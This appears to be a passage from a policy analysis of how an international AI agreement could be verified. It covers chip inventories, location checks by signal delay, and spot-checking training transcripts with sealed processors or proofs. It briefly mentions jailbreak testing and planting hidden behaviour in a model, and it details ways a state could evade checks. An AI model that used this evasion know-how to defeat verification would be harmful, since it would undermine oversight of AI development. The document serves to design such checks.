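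An agency can usually only refer a violation to another body. For nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the last resort is the Security Council, where both the United States and China have a veto. States may also lose interest in violations that do not threaten them. Middle Eastern members of the NPT did little about North Korea's violations, and East Asian states did little about Iraq's.

The parties may disagree about who should run the agency. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Western side in the 1961 nuclear test-ban talks proposed a worldwide detection system under a single administrator. The Soviet Union wanted three people in charge and insisted on a veto over inspections, because it did not want its defence to depend on "the will of a third party". China could make the same objection to an AI agency with a Western director, and the United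 States to one it could not control.

Having a neutral third state verify compliance would be easier than setting up a new agency. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) argues for such a state because a verifier with its own frontier companies might go easy on them or use inspections to spy on their rivals. Australia has no such companies, and it has long experience with nuclear monitoring and 160 data centres in which to test methods. But it is an American ally, and the article concedes that Beijing and Washington would be unlikely to trust it equally. The article therefore recommends that Australia contribute to a multilateral body.

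A state that both sides trust is hard to find, and either power could put economic pressure on a small one. After the Korean War, each side chose two neutral countries to supervise the armistice. One side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, which were both communist. The four countries could seldom agree on violations, and their inspection teams stopped work in 1956.

No judge can make the United States or China accept a verdict, so the most workable arrangement may be to separate establishing the facts from deciding how to respond. Technical staff from both countries, and perhaps a few others, would report by a fixed date on what they found and where they disagreed. Each government could then decide for itself whether to respond, within limits agreed beforehand. If the experts deadlocked, the public would still not know who was right, but the deadlock would not use up the time available to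 respond.

### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban dispute introduced earlier began with the difficulty of telling underground explosions from earthquakes. In *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*, Goodby, who worked on the talks at the agency, writes that seismometers of the time might not record a small explosion set off in a large cavern.

The governments observed a moratorium on tests from 1958, without inspections, while they negotiated. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, lists doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing among the problems that hampered the talks. By mid-1961 American officials feared that the Soviet Union was already testing in secret, and American military leaders wanted to resume testing. The Soviet Union openly resumed its tests in September.

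By then, the number of inspections had become a symbol. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the Soviet Union offered three a year in August 1960, while the United States proposed 20. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send spies. Soviet leaders later became interested in automatic seismic stations, but Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that scientists expected these to leave the cause of some tremors in doubt, so a modest number of inspections would still be necessary.

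A misunderstanding made things worse. In late 1962 the American negotiator Arthur Dean talked informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviets came away believing the United States would accept two to four inspections a year, but Dean insisted he had mentioned eight to ten. In December Khrushchev, thinking he was accepting an American offer, told Kennedy he would allow two or three. Kennedy believed the Senate would never approve so few after American negotiators had recently asked for 20.

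At the talks in New York in January 1963, the Soviet delegates would discuss only the number of inspections. The Americans and British wanted to discuss how inspections would work and where the automatic stations would go, since fewer inspections might be needed if they worked better. In an invented example, 50 tremors a year are unexplained and inspectors choose among them at random. Three inspections then give a 6% chance of catching a given explosion, and seven give 14%. If better instruments leave only 20 tremors unexplained, three inspections give 15%. Better instruments could have improved detection more than four extra inspections, but the number was easier to defend at home.

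The talks failed, and Khrushchev felt that the West had rejected a concession he had made at some political risk. By April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were asking for seven inspections a year. In a letter reproduced in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, they told Khrushchev that the remaining difference "should not be impossible to resolve". *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from the time on Papers Past, cited unnamed sources who believed the West had also suggested 30 inspections over seven years, slightly more than four a year. In July Khrushchev refused all inspections, and the governments quickly agreed on a treaty that did not cover underground tests.

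Perhaps no number of inspections would have worked. In 1962 Secretary of State Dean Rusk thought haggling was useless because the Soviet Union had repeatedly said it would accept none. But doubts about seismology gave opponents on both sides a respectable reason to refuse. American sceptics could always ask for more certainty, while Soviet sceptics could say the extra inspections were for spying. Uncertainty about what a data centre is calculating could give opponents of an AI agreement similar reasons to refuse.

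Missing a single violation also matters more under an AI agreement, because a state may need only one secret training run. A state developing nuclear warheads usually needs a series of tests, and each one gives inspectors another chance to discover a violation. In the invented example, five explosions would raise the chance of at least one discovery from 6% to about 27% with three inspections, and from 14% to about 53% with seven. Negotiators could tie the number of inspections to the number of unexplained events instead of fixing it permanently, which would also reward states for keeping complete records.

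Governments sometimes choose not to pursue a doubtful signal. In June 1963 American sensors picked up what might have been a Soviet nuclear test in the atmosphere. By Goodby's account, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs suggested a public statement, Macmillan advised silence, and Kennedy let the matter pass. The negotiators finished the treaty the following month. Kennedy's restraint protected the talks, but the same restraint during an AI pause could leave no time to respond to a real breakout.

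### Relaxing the limits, and leaving

An agreement also needs terms for ending without a violation. The states may decide that AI has become safe enough to develop, or one of them may decide that the limits no longer suit it. Finke looked at arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for declaring its purpose achieved. The treaties mostly regulate early withdrawal by a state.

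The START treaties on nuclear arms ran for fixed terms that the parties could renew. The first, signed in 1991, ran for 15 years and allowed five-year extensions. A party could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. New START ran for ten years, allowed one extension of up to five years, and required three months' notice for withdrawal. The parties extended it only days before it was due to expire in February 2021, and it ended in 2026 without a successor. The fixed terms forced governments to reconsider the agreement regularly, but they also let it lapse when relations were bad.

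A fixed term has another weakness for AI, because companies that expect the limits to end on a known date can build data centres and prepare experiments to move very quickly afterwards. The parties could instead tie any relaxation to evidence that the danger has fallen, and Finke compares several kinds of such evidence. A council of experts might judge whether safety research has advanced far enough, though governments may weigh the risks differently from the council and resent its power. A long period without AI accidents would be easier to observe, but it would be weak evidence that more capable systems are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

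Even a test of a specific safeguard can mislead. In one example Finke gives, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Relaxing a treaty's limits after the first result would have been premature.

Finke recommends a term of five years, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. Those conditions would need the states' approval. If the states could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This protects states from being bound by experts they distrust, but if extension needs everyone's consent, a state that wants the agreement to end can reject every proposal. If the limits instead continued until all states agreed to relax them, a state that wanted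 to keep them would have the same power. If unanimity seems unlikely, Finke suggests letting a chosen group of members decide.

The two analyses are hard to combine because five years is more than three times as long as Gan's baseline agreement would last. Gan suggests detection deadlines that tighten as the pause goes on, or an earlier scheduled restart. The parties to a five-year treaty could therefore hold a technical review every six months to recalculate the response window from the latest chip counts.

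Finke would let a state withdraw with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, meaning that a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up with the members. Developers have completed a frontier data centre in as little as four months, so a longer notice period could leave members bound while the outsider overtook them. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave the withdrawal clause out, because states have used such clauses in disputed ways. North Korea left the NPT in 2003, and many members still do not recognise its departure. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences.

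Omitting the withdrawal clause would not keep a determined great power in the agreement. The state might cheat secretly instead of announcing its departure, and the other parties would lose the warning. Four months' notice lets them prepare to restart at the same time as the departing state, provided that inspectors stay in its data centres until the last day.

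## Counting AI chips and confirming where they are

In compute accounting, a state shows that it has too few spare chip-hours for a forbidden training run. The method covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. At the speed assumed earlier, about 7,900 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year, so a verifier can tolerate a few missing chips but not a few thousand.

### Keeping an inventory

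The parties would begin by declaring every data centre that holds AI chips, with the number and type of chips in each. Scher and Thiergart warn that the first list may be quite difficult to compile, because owners already have millions of chips and nobody has tracked them centrally. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate of 20.2 million chips worldwide, some with no known owner. The work would be easier if owners moved their chips to a few sites, and they could still use the chips remotely.

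The declaration becomes a registry once it lists each chip by serial number, with its owner and location. When a chip moves, the sender and the recipient both report it, so a false report by one of them shows up as a mismatch. Governments have little of this information today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) points out that American export records show what companies have shipped over the years, not what is in a building now. One American programme required certain data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, but the November 2026 chip rule abolished it (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister, by contrast, said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

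A state could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a state with a million H100s could report 4,500 failures a year without arousing suspicion. If none of those chips had really failed, they could complete the forbidden run in about 21 months. Inspectors would have to see or collect broken chips before removing them from the registry.

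Inspectors can't examine every chip, but a random sample will probably reveal a large shortfall. Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips and 100 of them are missing. Inspectors who pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 10 are missing, the chance falls to 26%. But a state that took 10 chips from each of ten such sites would be no less likely to be caught than if it took all 100 from one, because inspectors who checked 300 chips at every site would again have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

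Inspecting a sample of chips doesn't help if the chips shown are fakes. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for equipment already sent to China. A better test than checking labels is to switch on the chosen chip and have it sign a new message. Recent Nvidia chips contain a secret cryptographic key for this purpose, which a replica would not have.

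An owner might also move the same chips from site to site ahead of the inspectors. Short-notice inspections and cameras covering the racks and exits between visits make this harder. The IAEA already leaves cameras in tamper-indicating containers at nuclear sites, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands.

### Following new chips from the factory

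New chips are easier to track than existing ones because they pass through few factories. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make cutting-edge AI chips. These plants print the circuits on silicon wafers, and a packaging plant then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten find no current alternative to TSMC's packaging at a comparable scale or yield. After testing, the chips go to server makers and then to data centres.

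Inspectors could count parts and chips at each production step and compare the results. For example, if memory makers delivered enough stacks for 100,000 AI chips but the packaging plant reported only 90,000 finished ones, inspectors could ask to see the spare stock or faulty parts that might explain the gap. Hiding 10,000 chips would require false records at several companies, often in different countries. If a plant refused to cooperate, the agreement could require it to stop production.

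The United States already requires certain chip manufacturers to send BIS quarterly reports on the companies whose designs they make. The November rule also narrowed the ways in which manufacturers and packaging firms can show that an unapproved designer's chip is not restricted, according to Morrison Foerster. Chips are harder to track after they leave the factory. Avellar and Grunewald describe a few large distributors that supply many small resellers around the world, and documents from any of them can be false.

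A second supply chain, independent of these firms, would weaken the method even if the country that controlled it joined the agreement. If China made its own lithography machines, memory and processors, inspectors could still count chips at Chinese factories, but one government would have power over every company in the chain and could make them falsify their records to match. If the country stayed outside the agreement, inspectors could not determine how many chips existed.

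Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. They expect this to change as violations require fewer and lower-quality chips. Ansari likewise warns that production may not stay concentrated until the more advanced tools are ready. Tracking sales of chipmaking machines would give inspectors some warning of a new factory.

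### Measuring distance by delay

Between inspections, a chip could help show where it is. Most proposals measure how quickly it answers a trusted server, called a landmark, at a known place. Satellite navigation is a poor alternative because its signals often can't get through data-centre walls and an attacker can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

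The landmark sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark checks the signature and the time taken. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. If the round trip takes t seconds and signals travel at speed v, the chip can be no further away than

v × t / 2

Signals in a typical optical fibre travel about 200,000 km per second, according to IETF (2026), a draft from the internet's main standards body. A round trip of 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, since cables rarely run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. But part of the route could go by radio, which is about 50% faster than fibre, so a cautious verifier would use a radius of 1,500 km.

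If the landmark is in Singapore, even the wider circle excludes mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, but not Malaysia or much of Indonesia. More landmarks give more circles, and the chip must be where they all overlap. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test of this principle on a rented chip. The test accepted the chip's true site and ruled out 9 of 11 false sites around the world, leaving two possible.

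This is good enough for many export controls, which mainly concern which country a chip is in. Verifying an AI agreement between the United States and China would usually require knowing which building it is in, because a chip in an undeclared data centre 50 km from its registered site would also be a violation. CSET, an American think tank, estimates the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A landmark inside the declared data centre could improve the accuracy, but someone would have to guard the landmark.

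A cheater can delay an answer but can't make it travel faster than light, so a fast answer is strong evidence that the key is nearby, while a slow one proves little. However, a cheater who took control of a landmark could make it report false times. Someone who extracted the key from the chip could also leave a small computer near the landmark to answer on the chip's behalf. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to stop a leading state with physical access. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognising a chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

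The verifier also has to decide how long a chip may take to answer. *5G CATS* (2026), a design for checking locations over mobile networks, calculates that each extra millisecond allowed lets a cheater keep the chip about 100 km farther away by fibre. But if the limit is too strict, ordinary network delays cause false alarms. In simulations, a low-delay mobile service reduced the variation in delay to 2.6 milliseconds, and the check then rejected every attempt to relay an answer over 300 km. Erasing a chip's key after one failed check would still have disabled honest owners' machines, so the design instead suspends the chip's work until it passes again.

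Even a perfect location check would not reveal what a chip is computing or who is using it from abroad. It also can't find a chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or on a lorry. Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle, since two estimates are both tiny compared with the price of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Ansari, drawing on the same earlier study, gives less than $1 million in total over several years.

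### Methods designed for export controls

Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They suggest that the same checks could later support an AI agreement. The table gives their ratings, which are judgements, not test results. "Established" means that export officials or other inspectors already use the method, and "novel" means that nobody uses it yet.

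| Method | What the checker does | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Traces a sample of chips through invoices and shipping records | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Visits and checks serial numbers | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video | Watches chips through installed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup |
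| Directed video tour | Tells staff with a camera where to go and what to open | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random return | Has the owner send in a chosen chip at short notice | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Signal delay | Times answers to landmarks | Novel | High | Not invasive |
| Customer identity checks | Looks for hidden owners and links to banned buyers | Established | Medium | Not invasive |
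| Audit of those checks | Reviews whether sellers did them properly | Relatively established | Medium | Not invasive |
| Line-of-business check | Compares the declared use with the customer's business | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| Audit of rented compute | Adds up what cloud companies supplied to each customer | Novel | Medium | Relatively invasive |

Some of these ratings look generous for a treaty. Avellar and Grunewald rate signal delay as highly effective even against well-resourced groups with state links, yet they describe several ways around it. Random return is clever because the inspector doesn't have to enter the data centre. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a selected chip to a nearby American embassy or similar office. But a flight from southern China to Singapore takes about four hours, so a smuggled chip could arrive in time. And if the rule concerns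 a particular building, returning the chip shows only that the owner still has it, not that it was kept there.

Checks on customers would help catch companies that break their own government's rules, but they are of little use if the government itself is cheating, since it can supply a respectable company to act as the buyer.

As of early December 2026, no American law required chips to prove their location. A bill called the Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Even if the Act passes, the department might not choose signal delay. The March 2026 version also allowed "periodic" audits,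 and Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move chips before a visit they expected.

The industry has disagreed about whether tracking would work. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which uses server data and signal delays to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas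 Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world total estimated by Epoch AI. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, disclosed no penalties. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the software works on the H100's generation of chips but confirms identity cryptographically only on the two newer generations. It also sends operating data to an Nvidia cloud service. China would be unlikely to accept an American company verifying its data centres, so a treaty would need landmarks and software that both sides could inspect.

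### Chips and plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have kept similar accounts for decades. What a plant held at the start of a period, plus what it received, minus what it shipped, should equal what it holds at the end, and inspectors investigate any difference. The same method works for chips and can be more accurate, because chips come in whole units with serial numbers that an honest data centre can count exactly. A plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kg, and the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb.

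However, the number of chips needed for a dangerous model may fall quickly, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes slowly. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues assume, work that takes 7,900 H100s today would take 880 two years from now and about 100 four years from now. For a state with a million H100s, the tolerable error would shrink over those four years from 0.8% of its stock to 0.01%, and newer, faster chips would shrink it further.

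Plutonium is also radioactive, which helps inspectors find it. Lost AI chips look much like other computer equipment, so inspectors have to rely more on never losing track of them. Making a bomb from a civilian plant's plutonium usually requires moving it elsewhere, but a chip can be used in a forbidden training run without leaving its registered rack. An accurate inventory of chips would therefore reveal less about compliance than an accurate inventory of plutonium does.

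The NPT also differs politically from an AI agreement between the United States and China. It doesn't make either country account for the plutonium in its weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover both countries' chips from the start, including those their armed forces use.

### What a registry tells a rival

A rival could learn from a complete registry how much computing power a state has, how fast it is growing and what share belongs to the armed forces. The registry would also serve as a list of targets, because it would give the address of every data centre, including small military ones that satellites may have missed. Companies could use it to see when a competitor was preparing a larger training run.

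The parties could reduce this exposure by sealing the registry. Each state would write an entry for every site, containing the address, the chips' serial numbers and a long random number. It would then give the other side only a hash commitment for each entry and the total number of chips. The random number prevents the other side from testing likely addresses until one matches. If a state has 400 sites, the other side might choose 20 at random, and the state would reveal those entries and admit inspectors. The other side would learn 20 addresses instead of 400, though repeated rounds would gradually reveal more.

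Sealing also helps when the verifier finds a suspicious building by other means. The verifier can ask the state for the building's entry, and a state that never declared the building can't produce an entry that matches an existing fingerprint. But the verifier can't add up entries it hasn't seen or notice when the same chips are listed at two sites. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the sealed entries add up to the declared total and that no serial number appears twice. Neither the fingerprints nor the proof would show that the list was complete.

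Delaying disclosure is a simpler protection. The parties could exchange totals immediately and site details six months later, when a company's plans are less sensitive. But in Gan's example the response window falls below seven months during the second year of a pause, and a six-month delay would use up most of it. Delay also does little to protect against attack, because a data centre will usually still be in the same place.

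Location checks can reveal less than the registry does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a secure device, attached to the chip, that contacts the landmarks, possibly without identifying itself, and works out its own location. It then signs a statement that it is "in an allowable area" and reveals nothing more. This would suit a rule that chips must stay in a particular country. For a rule that chips must stay at declared sites, the device would need a list of those sites, and both governments would have to trust that nobody had built in a secret way to read the list.

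Armed forces may refuse to declare their chips even on a sealed list. The parties could let each side keep a fixed number of military chips at unlisted sites, but the quota would have to be far below 7,900 H100s to prevent a side from using them to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The quota would also have to fall as training became more efficient.

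## Checking a declared computation without seeing its contents

A registry can show how many chips a state has and where they are, but not what the chips are computing. The verifier has to rely on the prover's account for that. A full record of a training run would settle most questions, but it would contain the weights, training data and code, which a rival would most like to steal. The verifier therefore has to check whether the record is true without reading it. Checking whether the record is complete is a separate problem, which calls for devices that monitor the whole data centre.

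### Shavit's procedure

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to do this for large training runs. It adapts an older practice of spot-checking work that someone has sent out to distant computers. The procedure has five steps:

1. During training, the prover saves the state of the model at regular intervals, together with the data, code and settings used between one save and the next. The result is a training transcript made up of many segments.
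2. The prover computes a hash of each saved file and gives the hashes to the verifier. The files stay with the prover.
3. The verifier picks some segments at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust receives the files for those segments and checks them against the hashes. It then starts from the first saved state, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved state.
5. The computer tells the verifier only whether the segments passed. If they did, it can apply the treaty's rule to the transcript, for instance by adding up the FLOP and reporting whether the total is below the cap.

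A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight in the file changes the whole string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The hash therefore commits the prover to one version of the record, and the verifier can't work backwards from it to the weights. The prover has to hand over the hashes before the verifier picks which segments to check. Otherwise the prover could record those segments honestly and invent the rest.

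Shavit also wanted to check the transcript against the chips themselves. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the prover would have to produce a transcript that accounted for each one. This would help expose a run the prover had left out, but it requires chips that keep such fingerprints.

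Repeating a segment shows that its end follows from its beginning, but a prover might still construct a false history in which every segment passes. It could try to work backwards from a finished model and make up training data that seem to lead to it. This problem remained unsolved, though handing over hashes every day during the run should make such a forgery harder, because the prover would have to invent the history before it knew how the run would end.

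### How many segments to repeat

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false and that the verifier picks n segments at random from a very large record. The chance of picking at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^n

As with the missing chips, if 1% of the segments are false, 300 checks give the verifier about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If 0.1% are false, it needs about 3,000 checks for the same chance. As a rule of thumb, the verifier needs 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of segments that are false, however long the record is.

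The treaty determines how small a fraction of false records the verifier needs to detect. If a state with a million H100s disguised a secret run of 10^26 FLOP as other work, about 0.8% of its records for the year would be false. Around 380 checks would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. But someone planting a hidden behaviour in a model might need to alter only a few segments. If one segment in a million were false, the verifier would have to repeat nearly all the segments. Sampling is therefore better suited to limits on the amount of computation than to rules about what goes into a model.

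Repeating segments of a run can take little compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier. If the run is divided into a million segments, one H100 would need about 69 hours to repeat a segment, and a cluster of 100 could repeat 300 segments in about nine days. Those 100 chips would cost around $3 million at the 2025 price given earlier. Repeating 3,000 segments would take the same cluster almost three months, which is a large part of a seven-month response window.

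Storage is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the model's state takes up 10 terabytes, a plausible size for a model with a trillion weights. Saving it a million times would take 10 million terabytes. Saving it 10,000 times would take 100,000 terabytes, but each segment would be 100 times as long, and the 100 chips would need more than two years to run 300 checks.

The prover could instead keep hashes of all the states but full copies of only a few. If the verifier picked a segment whose starting state was missing, the prover would recreate that state by repeating the training from the nearest earlier copy. This works only if the repeated training gives exactly the same numbers, because otherwise the recreated state won't match its hash.

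### Why an honest rerun may not match

Computers round the numbers they store, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. If a machine keeps only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. AI chips add up many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many chips share the work. In training, each step starts from the result of the one before, so small differences build up.

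For this reason, the trusted computer uses hashes only to confirm that it has the prover's original files. It then compares the numbers in the old and new results, accepting small differences. Too loose a tolerance lets a cheater hide changes inside it, but if the tolerance is too tight, honest provers will fail. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per segment, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time, so the computer should rerun a failed segment again before anyone makes an accusation.

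Exact matches are easier to get with identical chips and software and a fixed order of calculations. But rivals under a treaty may use different chips, and some operations have no exactly repeatable version on some hardware.

### Sealed processors, and a system that uses them

The trusted computer could be a trusted execution environment in the prover's data centre. This is a sealed part of a processor that hides its data even from the machine's owner. Before the check, both sides read the program. The processor then runs it and uses a secret key from the manufacturer to sign a statement that this program produced this result.

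Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built AFTUNE, which works this way. It is for companies that pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model on their data, or to run it, but may not see the weights. These customers can't easily tell whether the provider skipped half the training or used a cheaper model. With AFTUNE, the provider trains on ordinary chips and hands over hashes as it goes. The customer later picks parts of the recorded computation, and a sealed processor on the provider's premises repeats them.

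The sealed memory on AFTUNE's test machines held only 16 gigabytes, too little for a large model and everything needed to train it. AFTUNE therefore divides the record by training step and by the model's layers, each of which passes its results to the next. One block might cover four layers over eight steps, and the processor can check it without loading the rest of the model. Each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs, so a false entry has to match the blocks around it. The chain of blocks leads back to the original model, whose hash the provider has already published, and to the customer's own data.

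Jin and colleagues measured the overhead on two openly available language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights. Smaller blocks slowed training more but were quicker to check.

| Measurement | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Extra training time | 18–36% | 11–28% |
| Storage for 2,048 training examples | 131–201 GB | 179–304 GB |
| Time to check one training block | 21–76 seconds | 30–122 seconds |
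| Extra time to answer a request | 4–14% | 7–15% |
| Storage for one request | 0.8–3.8 MB | 0.9–3.2 MB |

These overheads are small compared with running everything inside the seal, which made training a small image model take about 31 times as long as ordinary training. But the training figures come from a simple optimiser (the method that adjusts the weights). With AdamW, a more complex and widely used optimiser, the extra training time for the 8-billion-weight model rose from 21% to 33%, and the larger model did not fit on the test hardware.

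The experiments were also far below frontier scale. If storage grew in proportion to the number of training examples, 100 million examples would take almost 9,000 terabytes, even for the 14-billion-weight model with the largest blocks. A service that answered a billion requests a day would add at least 800 terabytes a day, although the prover could delete most of this once the verifier had picked its samples.

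The tolerance caused a problem for inference. Developers often store each number in 16 bits to save time and memory, but with the 16-bit format that Jin and colleagues tested, rounding errors were large enough to hide changes that altered a model's answer. With 32 bits, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller and easy to tell apart from such changes. They therefore treat 32 bits as the minimum for checking inference, which would slow down a developer that normally uses fewer. Training records did not have this problem, because harmful changes to the weights were much larger than the rounding errors even with 16 bits.

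AFTUNE's detection rates are much higher for large violations than for small ones. If a provider skipped a quarter of the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would expose it 87% of the time. If it altered 10% of the weights at a single step, the customer would have to check half the blocks for a 50% chance of detecting the change. These rates apply only if the provider can't guess which blocks the customer will choose. Checks made during training can give it clues, so Jin and colleagues prefer to wait until the end. Treaty inspectors could hardly wait that long when a run lasts months, so they would have to check in batches and keep changing how they choose blocks.

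AFTUNE assumes a less dangerous opponent than a treaty would face. Its customers supply the training data and know what the provider should have done with them, but a state checking a rival's run would know neither the data nor the plan. The system also assumes that nobody breaks into the sealed processor. Researchers have published attacks that extract secrets from such processors when the attacker has physical access to the machine. A prover checking itself would always have that access, and if it obtained the signing key, it could sign false results.

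Cameras, seals and inspections could make such an attack harder to hide, but the verifier would still have to trust the manufacturer, which might be from the rival country. Information can also leak through the power supply. Harack and colleagues point out that someone who measures a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from the chip, even when the processor is sealed. Measuring average power use over longer periods doesn't carry the same risk.

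Sealed AI chips would avoid repeating the work on a slower processor, and some leading chips already have this feature. But a frontier run needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, and in 2025 most AI chips could not encrypt their fastest connections. Nvidia was adding this encryption to its next generation of chips. Until chips with it are common, sealed processors are more practical for checking samples than for protecting a whole frontier run.

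### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof requires no trusted machine. The prover's software translates the computation into a huge set of equations and commits to the hidden numbers in them. It then answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if the equations did not hold. The verifier learns only that the hidden weights and data give the stated result. Both sides have to trust the mathematics and the software, but they can check these in public.

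In 2023 Shavit considered such proofs too slow for large training runs, and they still were in 2026. For inference, Jin and colleagues put the extra computation required by the best systems at thousands of times that of the inference itself. Proving one token, which is a word or part of a word, could take up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, so a 500-token answer could take more than five days. Jin and colleagues also cite a system that proves the training of a language model, but only for a method that adjusts a small part of the weights.

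Proving only a sample of the training run's segments would take less computation. If a proof takes 3,000 times as much computation as the work it covers, proving 300 segments out of a million would take almost as much as the original training run. That would be expensive, but a great power could conceivably afford it. However, nobody has shown that the method works at anything like this scale. Each segment of a 10^26 FLOP run would be about four billion times as large as the 13-billion-weight model's computation for one token. The proofs are more useful for small calculations, such as checking the totals in a sealed chip registry.

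### A cluster that both sides trust

Shavit proposed running the check on a separate cluster with no outside connection, which would output only whether the transcript passed. Both sides would inspect the machines and the program beforehand. The prover would bring the files for the sampled segments, and the operators would erase them after the check.

Nuclear experts have developed a similar arrangement for confirming that an object is a real warhead. Radiation measurements could show this but would also reveal design secrets. An information barrier takes the measurements inside a closed box, compares them with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. Britain and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, started developing one together in 2007. They used fairly simple electronics so that both could examine them. Governments have tested such devices in exercises, but no arms control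 treaty yet relies on one to confirm warheads.

The owner of the warhead fears that the box will leak secrets, and the inspector fears a hidden switch that turns the light green. Both can gain some confidence if they build several identical boxes, choose one at random for the measurement and take another apart. An AI cluster is much harder to examine because its processors have billions of tiny parts. Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to check the entire structure of an advanced chip after it leaves the factory, and the techniques that might work would destroy the chip. The parties could still open a random sample of chips, or buy the cluster's chips from ordinary stock so that nobody knew in advance which ones would go into it.

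A series of yes-or-no answers can also reveal secrets, since twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from a million. A warhead inspector asks the same question about each object, but an AI verifier might want to ask many questions about one model. The parties would have to agree on the questions and limit their number. Otherwise, each side could use the cluster to learn the size of the other's model or the source of its data.

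The table compares the three ways of hiding the contents.

| Method | Who or what both sides must trust | What can still leak | Cost in 2026 | Frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | The chip's manufacturer; protection against physical attack | Timing and power use; everything inside if an attacker breaks the seal | 11–36% extra training time in AFTUNE's language-model tests, plus storage and checking | Plausible for samples, but untested |
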